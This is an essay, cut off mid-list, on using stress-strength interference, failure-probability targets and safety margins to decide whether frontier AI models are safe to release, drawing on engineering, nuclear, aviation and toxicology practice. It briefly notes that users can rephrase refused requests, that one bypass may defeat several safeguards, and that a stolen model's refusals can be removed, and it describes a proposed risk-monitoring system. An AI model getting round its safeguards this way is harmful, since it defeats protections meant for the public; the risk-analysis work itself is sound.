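# Failure-Probability Targets and Safety Margins for Frontier AI: Can Stress-Strength Interference Work When Catastrophes Cannot Be Sampled?

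## From safety factors to computed failure probabilities

Stress-strength interference is a method for computing how likely something is to fail. Engineers treat the load on a part and the part's strength (the load that would break it) as uncertain quantities, and calculate the probability that the load exceeds the strength. The design passes if that probability is low enough. Before the method spread in the second half of the twentieth century, engineers mostly made a part stronger than the expected load by a fixed multiple, which they trusted to cover whatever they did not know.

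Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, face the same kind of decision when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that staff at two leading developers doubted whether their strongest models could be released safely. Yet the worst outcomes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands, have never occurred, and nobody can stage them repeatedly to estimate their probability, as an engineer can pull a hundred cables apart in a laboratory to learn how strong they are.

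Some developers already use numerical criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule for deployment: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. Anyone who has the benchmark can check this by counting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal from some researchers, who want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case would argue that the probability of the model causing a catastrophe stays below an acceptable threshold for the whole period of deployment. That probability can't be found by counting. Stress-strength interference is tempting here because it gives a probability for an event nobody has seen, using measurements of two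 things that people can observe.

### Safety factors and safety margins

Here, stress is the demand placed on a system, and strength is the greatest demand the system can withstand before it fails. A safety factor is the ratio of strength to expected stress that a design rule requires. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which by calculation can carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice. A safety margin is a reserve between expected stress and strength. In the strict engineering sense, it is a difference rather than a ratio, like the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. A cable that breaks at 40 kilonewtons under an expected load of 20 kilonewtons has a safety factor of 2 and a safety margin of 20 kilonewtons.

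People have presumably always built things stronger than necessary, but putting a number on the extra strength is more recent. Hansson notes that the earliest use of the term "safety factor" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from William Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* of 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

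Engineers chose safety factors from experience. Lobben (1910) wrote in *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* that only the "experience and good judgment of the designer" could fix the factor, which might be anywhere from 4 to 40. Some eighty years later, Latcha and Der Hovanesian, in *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design*, gave a typical range of 1.1 to over 20 and still attributed the choice to experience, testing and intuition. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a study for NASA, quotes a textbook's suggestion that "factor of ignorance" might be a better name.

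Safety factors can reasonably vary widely, since a temporary scaffold and a steam boiler need different reserves of strength. But a safety factor does not measure how often a part will break. A factor of 2 means only that the part is designed to bear twice the expected load.

### The probability that stress exceeds strength

The stress $X$ on a part and its strength $Y$ both vary. Gusts of wind differ from day to day, and two cables from the same production line break at slightly different loads. The part fails when $X$ exceeds $Y$.

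Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of course notes, builds up the calculation one slice of stress at a time. The same steps give the probability of failure:

- The stress falls in a narrow band of width $dx$ around some value $x$ with probability $f(x)\,dx$, where $f$ is the probability density of stress.
- A part under that stress fails if its strength lies below $x$. This has probability $G(x)$, where $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of strength.
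- The product $f(x)\,G(x)\,dx$ is the probability that both things happen. Adding up the products over every possible value of stress gives the failure probability.

$$P_f = P(Y < X) = \int f(x)\,G(x)\,dx$$

The multiplication in the last step is legitimate only if stress and strength are independent, meaning that knowledge of the stress on a part reveals nothing about the part's strength. The word "interference" refers to the region where the two curves overlap on a graph. (The area of the overlap is not itself the failure probability, though it is easy to read the graph that way.)

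The integral works for curves of any shape. In one of Auburn University's examples, strength averages 100 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10, and stress averages 50 but follows an exponential distribution, which means many small loads and a few very large ones. Average strength is twice average stress, yet the part fails with probability 13.8%. Nearly all of that risk comes from variation in the stress. Making every part with a strength of exactly 100 would lower the failure probability only to 13.5%, while holding the stress at exactly 50, with strength varying as before, would lower it to about 3 in 10 million.

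When stress and strength both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), the integral collapses to something an engineer can do by hand. Take the safety margin $M = Y - X$. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the means, $\mu_Y - \mu_X$, and its variance is the sum of the variances, $\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_X^2$. Failure means that $M$ falls below zero, so all that matters is how many standard deviations separate the mean margin from zero. That number is the reliability index, β:

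$$\beta = \frac{\mu_Y - \mu_X}{\sqrt{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_X^2}}, \qquad P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi(-\beta)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls at least β standard deviations below its mean. If mean strength equals mean stress, β is 0 and the part fails half the time.

Suppose that the load on a cable averages 20 kilonewtons and that cables break at 40 on average. The safety factor is 2. If the standard deviation is 6 for the load and 7 for the strength, the denominator is $\sqrt{36 + 49}$, or about 9.2, so β is 2.17 and the failure probability is about 1.5%. Now suppose that steadier loads and more careful manufacturing reduce the standard deviations to 2 for the load and 3 for the strength. With the same means, the safety factor is still 2, but β rises to 5.55 and the failure probability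 falls to about 1.5 in 100 million.

A design rule that requires a safety factor of 2 would pass both sets of cables, although one is a million times more likely to fail than the other. The main attraction of computing the failure probability is that it distinguishes between such designs and shows a designer where to spend money. In this example, better quality control and steadier loads lower the failure probability as far as a much thicker cable would.

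β is really just another way of writing the failure probability, and engineers like it because numbers between 1 and 6 are easier to handle than strings of zeros. The correspondence below follows Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), also a set of course notes.

| Failure probability | Reliability index β |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 |
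| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.61 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 |

*Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper on the design of steel structures, gives typical values of β between 2 and 6 and a rule of thumb that each extra unit cuts the failure probability roughly tenfold. The rule is very rough because the apparent reduction grows with β, from about 17-fold between 2 and 3 to nearly 300-fold between 5 and 6.

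The safety factor has not vanished from any of this. Write $n$ for the ratio of mean strength to mean stress, and $v_X$ and $v_Y$ for the coefficients of variation, which are the standard deviations of stress and strength as fractions of their means. Then, as Elishakoff shows,

$$\beta = \frac{n - 1}{\sqrt{n^2 v_Y^2 + v_X^2}}$$

An engineer who knows the two coefficients can turn any safety factor into a failure probability, but some failure probabilities correspond to no safety factor. As $n$ grows, β approaches $1/v_Y$ and never passes it. If the standard deviation of a part's strength is a quarter of its mean, no safety factor can raise β above 4 or bring the failure probability below about 3 in 100,000. This limit is partly an artefact, because a normal curve that wide gives about 3 parts in 100,000 a strength below zero, which is impossible for a real part. This is a reason to be cautious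 about taking a normal curve literally far from its mean.

### From Freudenthal to Cornell

Alfred Freudenthal, an engineer who studied how materials deform, did more than anyone to bring this way of thinking into structural design. He published a long paper, "The Safety of Structures", in 1947. He joined Columbia University in 1949, according to a note on the history of its engineering school titled *Father of Structural Reliability* after his reputation. In a passage Elishakoff quotes, he complained that engineers refined their stress calculations ever further and then compared the results with limits derived from "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors".

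Freudenthal (1956), in *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure*, kept the safety factor but set out procedures for calculating it from the expected variation in loads and materials and the economics of the structure. His *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) goes further. Actual strength and actual stress both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value such as 2 marks only the middle of a distribution. The paper concludes that the probability of failure should replace the conventional notion of safety, or at least count as its "only rational quantitative measure". Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka (1966), in *The Analysis of Structural Safety*, summarised the work of an American Society of Civil Engineers task force on safety factors, which treated load and strength as random variables.

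Practising engineers, however, seldom knew the full distributions. *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) proposed a framework for a building code that needs only means and standard deviations (or coefficients of variation) and looks familiar to anyone who has used an ordinary code. It also used coefficients of variation to represent what Cornell called "professional" uncertainty, which includes poor workmanship, simplified analysis and guesses about loading. An engineer who knows only the means and spreads can still calculate β, but $\Phi(-\beta)$ then becomes what structural engineers call a notional probability, which is useful for ranking designs but does not predict how many buildings will collapse.

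### What an engineer must already know

Before using the formula, an analyst has to determine the shapes and parameters of the stress and strength distributions, establish that stress and strength are independent, and define exactly which event counts as failure.

The shape of the distributions matters most where the failure probability is smallest. For the better set of cables, with standard deviations of 2 and 3, suppose an engineer knows the means and standard deviations but not the shapes. A standard inequality then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 3.1%. If the distributions are normal, the probability is 1.5 in 100 million.

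The parameters are the means and standard deviations of stress and strength, and small errors in them can greatly change the computed failure probability. Elishakoff works through a case in which strength is known exactly and stress is normal with a standard deviation of 5% of its mean. A safety factor of 1.155 then gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and a factor of 1.30 gives 1 in a billion. An engineer who overestimates the strength by an eighth can therefore underestimate the failure probability by a factor of a million. Good data on standard deviations is also scarce. Joseph Shigley, who wrote a standard textbook on machine design, complained in 1970 that almost nobody published any, and two decades later Latcha and Der Hovanesian still called the shortage the major drawback of the approach.

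The formula assumes that load and strength are independent, but they can be positively or negatively correlated. Elishakoff gives an example of positive correlation in which the stronger members of some structures are also stiffer and so draw more of the load. The variance of the margin is then smaller than the formula assumes, and the true failure probability is lower than the computed one. Negative correlation is dangerous because heavy loads tend to fall on weak parts, which makes the true probability higher. With a correlation of −0.5, the failure probability of the more variable cables rises from 1.5% to 3.8%, which an engineer might accept. The relative increase is much larger for the less variable cables, whose failure probability rises roughly 150-fold, from 1.5 in 100 million to about 2 in a million.

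Finally, a failure probability requires a definition of failure, which is harder to give for AI than for a cable that either breaks or holds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions that the claim covers) and documented evidence. It counts unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action, as failure, along with wrong answers. The paper adds that the evidence holds only while the conditions the claim covers stay materially the same, which is a problem for a product whose developer keeps changing it.

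A failure probability also needs a unit of exposure, such as a year or an interaction. Auburn University's notes describe a dam that can hold back 20 feet of floodwater. Floods come about once every two years and average 4 feet, so the dam has a safety factor of 5. If flood heights follow an exponential distribution, any one flood overtops the dam with probability 0.67%. The probability rises to 3.3% over ten years and 6.5% over twenty. To get the twenty-year figure down to 1%, the dam would have to hold 27.6 feet. Repeated exposure matters much more for AI because a model can have so many interactions. A model that fails once in 100 million interactions will fail about ten times in a billion.

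The formula also doesn't determine what probability is acceptable. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history of American rules on building loads, leaves that decision to the people who write the codes, who must answer "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society as a whole. The developer with the 1-in-20 rule for restricted queries made that decision itself.

### Stress and strength in an AI model

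For an AI model, stress could be the difficulty or hostility of the situations its safeguards face, from a clumsy request for dangerous instructions to a patient expert's new trick for getting around the model's refusals. Strength would then be the greatest stress at which the safeguards still hold.

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) has already applied the formula to AI, though for a different purpose. It studies AI agents that write software to predict faults in machines. It treats an agent's capability as strength and the demands of a software design as stress, and uses the normal formula to calculate the chance that the agent completes the design. The results of repeated runs were reasonably consistent with this approach. A strong agent working from light designs, far inside its limits, got the same result both times on 56 of 58 test splits, while a weaker agent working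 from heavy designs, close to its limits, did so on only 47. But agents often fail at this kind of work. The smallest model in that part of the study completed fewer than a third of its runs with the heavier designs, even after the researchers had simplified them. The researchers could therefore observe failures directly and did not have to infer the probability of something that had never happened.

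The decision to release a model could use a probability target, a safety margin, or a margin calibrated to a target. Freudenthal's argument would suggest the first, under which a model is released only if its estimated failure probability is below the largest acceptable one. The second doesn't rest the decision on a computed probability, because a generous margin also protects against errors in the calculation and failures that nobody thought to include. Hansson defends this view for engineering in general. Under the third, specialists do the probability calculation once and convert it into simple margins that everyone else can check, much as modern building codes do with separate partial factors for loads and strengths.

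## The case for failure-probability targets

A probability target for an AI model might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, with "catastrophe" defined by the number of deaths or the financial loss. Supporters argue that every release carries some probability of catastrophe, even if nobody writes it down, and that writing it down helps people make better decisions.

One reason to set numerical targets is that numbers show where effort would do the most good. Suppose a developer estimates that, over a year, its model has a 6 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack that kills thousands, a 3 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a cyberattack on the same scale, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe after somebody steals it. Halving the biological risk would then achieve three times as much as eliminating the risk from theft. If the two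 would take similar resources, the developer should work on biology first. Ranking efforts this way is an ordinary use of risk management, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that it helps organisations track and verify the work afterwards.

A target also makes it harder for a developer to take on more risk unnoticed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies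 on their safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The companies may have had good reasons. But if a policy requires only that risk be "acceptable", a company can call its risk acceptable both before and after such a change. With a numerical target, it would have to report a higher probability or publicly raise the target. An auditor could also replace one of the developer's estimates with a more pessimistic one and check whether the model still met the target.

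### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set a target of about one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft, meaning a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people on board. They started from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. That gives one in ten million per flight-hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves one in a billion for each.

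Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for the annual risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills any particular person outside it. It regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, also recommended an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year for nuclear power, because people normally accept about that much risk in everyday life. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, present Starr's work as the model that AI governance should follow.

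The aviation and nuclear figures have different units, but they are easy to convert. Someone who spends 100 hours a year on an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each as likely as the limit allows, runs a risk of catastrophic failure of about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is between the two nuclear figures. This comparison is possible because both industries set numerical targets. It couldn't be made if one promised "robust" safety and the other "adequate" safety.

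Borrowing a number for AI requires choosing between two kinds of risk that Khlaaf and West distinguish. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person dies, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. Suppose an AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an attack that killed 8,000 people at random out of 8 billion. Each person's risk would be 1 in 10 billion per year, far below the level that the nuclear regulator considers broadly acceptable, but few people would call the model safe on that basis. The regulator has separate, stricter figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year and a lower level of 1 in 10 million. A target for AI catastrophes should probably limit societal risk, as these figures do.

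### Safety integrity levels

Engineers also set targets for individual safeguards. A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade for a protective function, such as cutting off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. Khlaaf and West give the ranges as follows.

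| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

An engineer chooses a level by working backwards from the harm. If the boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once every two years, and the owner can tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, so it needs to meet SIL 3.

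AI safeguards suit this treatment fairly well, since a refusal or a filter also matters only when it is needed. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which allows a failure probability on demand of just under 5%. That falls within SIL 1, the lowest level. The comparison makes the model look safer than it is, because a person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, whereas a boiler cannot adapt to get past its safety system. SIL 1 might still be enough, since the answer to one restricted question is a long way from a working weapon, but nobody can tell without a target for the final harm. The Future of Life Institute similarly criticizes xAI for not tying its numerical thresholds to any specific threat scenario.

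Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established thresholds with vaguer claims about what models can do or intend. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a particular use, and a safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using the safety case to set the target for how robust safeguards must be. They also object to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or given a probability.

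Their charge has some merit, although it doesn't support every kind of target. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military systems and insist that nobody can assess an AI system's safety apart from a specific use. A single figure for a general-purpose chatbot would probably not satisfy them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism from within safety engineering, where setting an acceptable level of risk is routine. It argues that safety cases for frontier AI tend to justify a finished model because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the argument for its safety. A target can inform such decisions if the developer sets it early enough.

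### What developers' frameworks contain

The December 2025 evaluation that quotes xAI's 1-in-20 rule scored twelve developers' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the developer states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability. No developer scored above 10% on this criterion. OpenAI scored 10% for roughly quantifying severe harm (thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses), but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta also scored 10%, for expressing a hope that its work would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. No framework documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate.

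Numerical thresholds of any sort were rare, and eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for thresholds that would signal a dangerous level of risk. OpenAI had one of the few clear examples. Its threshold for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Unlike a risk threshold, it includes no probability of harm. Leonie Koessler and colleagues would use both kinds, with risk thresholds mainly helping to set capability thresholds. The evaluation took its criteria from the practices of older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score means that a developer is far from those practices, not that it has broken a promise.

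Several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, updated their frameworks in the first half of 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute still found that thresholds were "rarely quantitative", which left the public little chance to scrutinise what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Developers and legislators mostly quantify the severity of a harm but describe its probability only in words. Anthropic's compliance framework covers large-scale harms such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage, and describes the probability as "foreseeable and non-trivial". Laws in California, New York and Illinois use more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a risk that is "foreseeable and material". The European Union's code of practice goes further and calls for clear, measurable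 thresholds for acceptable risk, plus safety margins.

### From a yearly target to a budget per interaction

A yearly target is of little use to the people who build safeguards until they know how often a safeguard may fail. Let $P$ be the target for the year, $N$ the number of interactions in a year, $q$ the probability that the safeguards fail in one interaction, and $c$ the fraction of those failures that lead to catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is $Nqc$. The probability of at least one catastrophe can't be greater than this, so the model meets the target if

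$$q \le \frac{P}{Nc}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 1 in 10,000 per year and people use the model a billion times a day, or 365 billion times a year.

| Failures that lead to catastrophe | Failure budget per interaction | Failures allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 |

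The safeguards may fail once in 10,000 years in the top row and about twice a week in the third. The allowed failure rate depends almost entirely on $c$, which nobody has observed, so a developer would have to estimate it from risk models or expert judgement.

It may be more sensible to count only the dangerous interactions, since most people want help with things like recipes and spreadsheets. Suppose that one interaction in 10 million comes from somebody with both the skill and the intention to kill on a large scale. That makes 36,500 a year. If one in 1,000 of the failures in these interactions leads to catastrophe, the safeguards can fail at most 2.7 times in a million demands. This is stricter than SIL 4, but a team can design for it. Three safeguards that each failed 1.4% of the time would achieve it if they failed independently, but they probably wouldn't, because an attacker who can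 get past one may well know how to get past the others. Tests may never be able to confirm such a low rate, but without the calculation the developer would not know what rate to aim for.

### Dividing the budget over components and time

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) show how to divide a failure budget within a single system as it runs. CENTRY is a proposed system that monitors an AI system's inputs and actions, estimates how much risk comes from each component (datasets, hardware and models), and intervenes when the risk gets too high. It might restrict a dataset, reduce the available computing power or switch to a safer model.

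Each component has a risk budget, the most expected harm that the operator will allow it to contribute. A "failure" in CENTRY means that a component exceeds its risk budget at some time step. It does not mean a catastrophe. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable probability that any failure occurs over the next $T$ steps, and divides it among the components and steps. With three components there are $3T$ opportunities to fail, so an equal division gives each one

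$$\frac{\delta}{3T}$$

If δ is 1% and the operator looks 1,000 steps ahead, each component can have at most about a 3.3 in a million chance of exceeding its budget at each step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total stays within 1% even if the failures are not independent. Aviation regulators used similar arithmetic when they divided one in ten million among a hundred failure conditions. An operator could also divide the total unequally, giving a larger share to a component whose risk is harder to reduce.

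The guarantee depends on how accurate the monitor's probabilities are. If they might be too low by some amount, the operator has to subtract that amount from every share. In the example, a possible underestimate of 3.3 in a million would use up the whole share. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that an operator would have to establish the monitor's accuracy for each system. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to get good probabilities, only a way to keep track of the risk once the operator has them.

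### Does a target license catastrophe?

Setting a target of 1 in 10,000 per year means accepting that a catastrophe might happen. Many people object to accepting any such risk and would rather developers promised to prevent catastrophes altogether.

Such a promise doesn't make the probability zero. Only a decision not to build or release the model could come close to that. A developer that refuses to give a number still accepts some probability of catastrophe, which might be 1 in a million or 1 in 50. Setting a target also doesn't have to mean permitting every risk below it. Britain's nuclear operators, for example, must keep reducing risk below the upper limit wherever this is reasonably practicable. Other rules can apply alongside a target. Banerjee and Raju propose that an organisation check whether a use is permitted at all before setting a risk budget for it.

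A stronger version of the objection is about who chooses the number. AI companies profit from their models, while other people bear much of the risk. Starr thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with estimating the risk, and Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers have taken over the decision about how much risk to accept. This is a good argument against letting developers set their own targets, but a weak one against having targets. A legislature can debate whether 1 in 10,000 is too high, but it has little to debate if the policy only requires the risk to be "acceptable".

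Small probabilities also add up. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for thirty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3%. Society might conceivably tolerate that for an event that kills a few thousand people, but surely not for one that could kill everybody. A regulator could instead set a target of 1 in 10,000 per year for the whole industry and divide it among the ten developers, allowing each 1 in 100,000. For human extinction the target would have to be far lower, and perhaps no developer could show that it had met it.

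## The case for keeping safety margins

If nobody can show that a model meets a probability target, its developer needs some other way to be cautious. Supporters of safety margins want the developer to keep a large margin even if the calculated probability of failure is tiny, because they doubt that the calculation covers everything that could go wrong. They don't object to calculating the probability as well.

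Hansson bases this position on a distinction from decision theory. A roulette player decides under "risk", which means the probabilities are known. Somebody choosing between two dinner parties decides under "uncertainty", with only a vague idea of the probabilities and perhaps of the possible outcomes. Almost all real decisions involve uncertainty, so engineers simplify when they treat the probabilities as known. People's reactions to a new technology are especially hard to quantify. For example, some drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and so lost part of the added safety. People who trust an AI model's safeguards might similarly check its work less carefully.

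### Five sources of failure

According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors protect against five sources of failure, which Hansson lists. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Source of failure | In a bridge | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Heavier lorries | More skilled or persistent attackers than the testers planned for |
| Worse materials than foreseen | A weak batch of steel | A filter that misses more dangerous requests in some languages |
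| Imperfect theory of the failure | A wrong model of metal fatigue | A wrong idea of how test scores relate to real danger |
| Unknown ways of failing | A kind of vibration nobody had studied | A kind of attack nobody has imagined |
| Human error | A slip in the drawings | A filter that somebody forgot to switch on |

Probabilities work well for describing loads and material properties because engineers can measure these repeatedly and see how much they vary. Even then, the calculation is unreliable for extreme values, where engineers often don't have enough data to distinguish between two distributions that give very different failure probabilities.

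The other three sources are mistakes or gaps in the engineers' own knowledge and work. An engineer with the wrong theory of metal fatigue could measure every load and every piece of steel perfectly and still get the wrong failure probability. More measurements would make the answer more precise but not more accurate. The calculated probability also leaves out any way of failing that nobody has thought of, however likely it is. Human error can be partly measured, since a factory can count how often its workers misread a gauge, but there is no such count for a one-off mistake in a new design.

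Hansson also doubts that a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates a failure probability of 1 in a million, then adds 1 in 1,000 for the chance of having made a serious mistake. The total now consists almost entirely of the allowance for mistakes, and if that allowance came from another calculation, that calculation could be wrong too.

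Extra strength can help with all five sources because it can make up for a higher load or weaker steel than expected, whatever the cause. But some margins cover more than others. A developer that holds back a model well before it could help build a weapon gets some protection even against routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, since a less capable model is probably less useful on any of them. Demanding a higher refusal rate than seems necessary gives no protection if somebody steals the model and removes the refusals.

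Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. On this view, a developer could use estimated probabilities to decide which safeguards to improve, but a low estimate wouldn't be enough to justify a release.

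### The ship without lifeboats

The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen supposedly watertight compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Some 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson imagines a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The probability of sinking is extremely low in the risk analysis, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved in the economic analysis. That money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

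Suppose, for illustration, that the lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the probability of sinking is 1 in 100,000, they cost $1 billion per life saved. If the probability is really 1 in 1,000, they cost $10 million per life saved, which is close to what American regulators consider worth spending. So the economic case against lifeboats depends on the risk analysis being right to within a factor of about 100, even though this type of ship has never sailed.

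The example is a convincing argument against removing a protection just because someone has calculated that nobody will need it. It is a less convincing argument for numerical safety factors, because lifeboats are a separate barrier that works even if everything the designers believed about the hull is false. A hull twice as strong might not help at all if the designers had misunderstood how hulls fail. The closest equivalent to lifeboats for AI would be something that still works after a model's safeguards have failed, like a stockpile of vaccines.

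The example also gives no rule for when to stop adding safeguards. Lifeboats can fail too, so by the same reasoning the ship seems to need a second set, and then a rescue ship following behind. Engineers do stop somewhere, presumably because they think further failures are too unlikely to be worth the money, which is a rough judgement of probability even if nobody writes it down.

### How toxicologists use safety factors

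Toxicologists have a problem that should be familiar to AI developers. They want to know how much of a chemical is safe for people, but it would be unethical to find out by giving people harmful doses. They test animals instead and divide the result by a series of safety factors, which they usually call uncertainty factors. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a common version of the formula:

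$$\text{RfD} = \frac{\text{NOAEL}}{U_A \times U_H \times U_S \times U_D \times M}$$

The NOAEL, or "no observed adverse effect level", is a dose at which the experimenters saw no harm in the animals. The RfD, or "reference dose", is a dose that is unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. Each divisor covers a particular gap in the evidence:

- $U_A$ covers the difference between animals and people, and is commonly 10.
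- $U_H$ covers unusually sensitive people, such as pregnant women, and is also commonly 10.
- $U_S$ covers the use of short studies to predict the effects of long exposure, and is normally less than 10.
- $U_D$ covers missing studies, and ranges from 1 to 100.
- $M$ covers anything else that experts consider relevant, and is normally less than 10.

If rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in a long, thorough study, the first two factors would give a reference dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for people. If the study had lasted only 90 days, a toxicologist might divide by another 5 and get 0.1.

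Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed safety factors with each other, although both had similar problems with them. Two fields with incomplete data seem to have arrived separately at much the same method. This is some evidence that the method is useful, but it might only mean that multiplying by a round number is easy to think of.

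Clausen and Cantwell think a safety-factor rule should be judged as a decision method, a practical procedure for people who must decide with limited time and data, rather than as a theory of what makes a decision right. Their example is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who tried to calculate the best distance from the probabilities and consequences of a crash would have to stop watching the road. The rule already contains a lot of information about reaction times and brakes, and a judgement about how much safety is enough.

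This defence applies only partly to AI. Drivers and engineers have learned from many accidents, and Clausen and Cantwell suggest that people have gradually adjusted some safety factors in response. AI developers have no experience of AI catastrophes, but they can learn from smaller failures, such as a safeguard that users got around or a model that turned out to be more capable than tests had suggested. Unlike drivers on a motorway, they can also wait for better data before releasing a model.

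### The margin in the EU's code of practice

The European Union has already made safety margins part of its approach to frontier AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on margins, and Meta is not on the list.

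Under Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a developer normally defines tiers for each large-scale risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and can go ahead only if it is. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

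- The sources of risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to get the model's best performance. The developer can also consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past.
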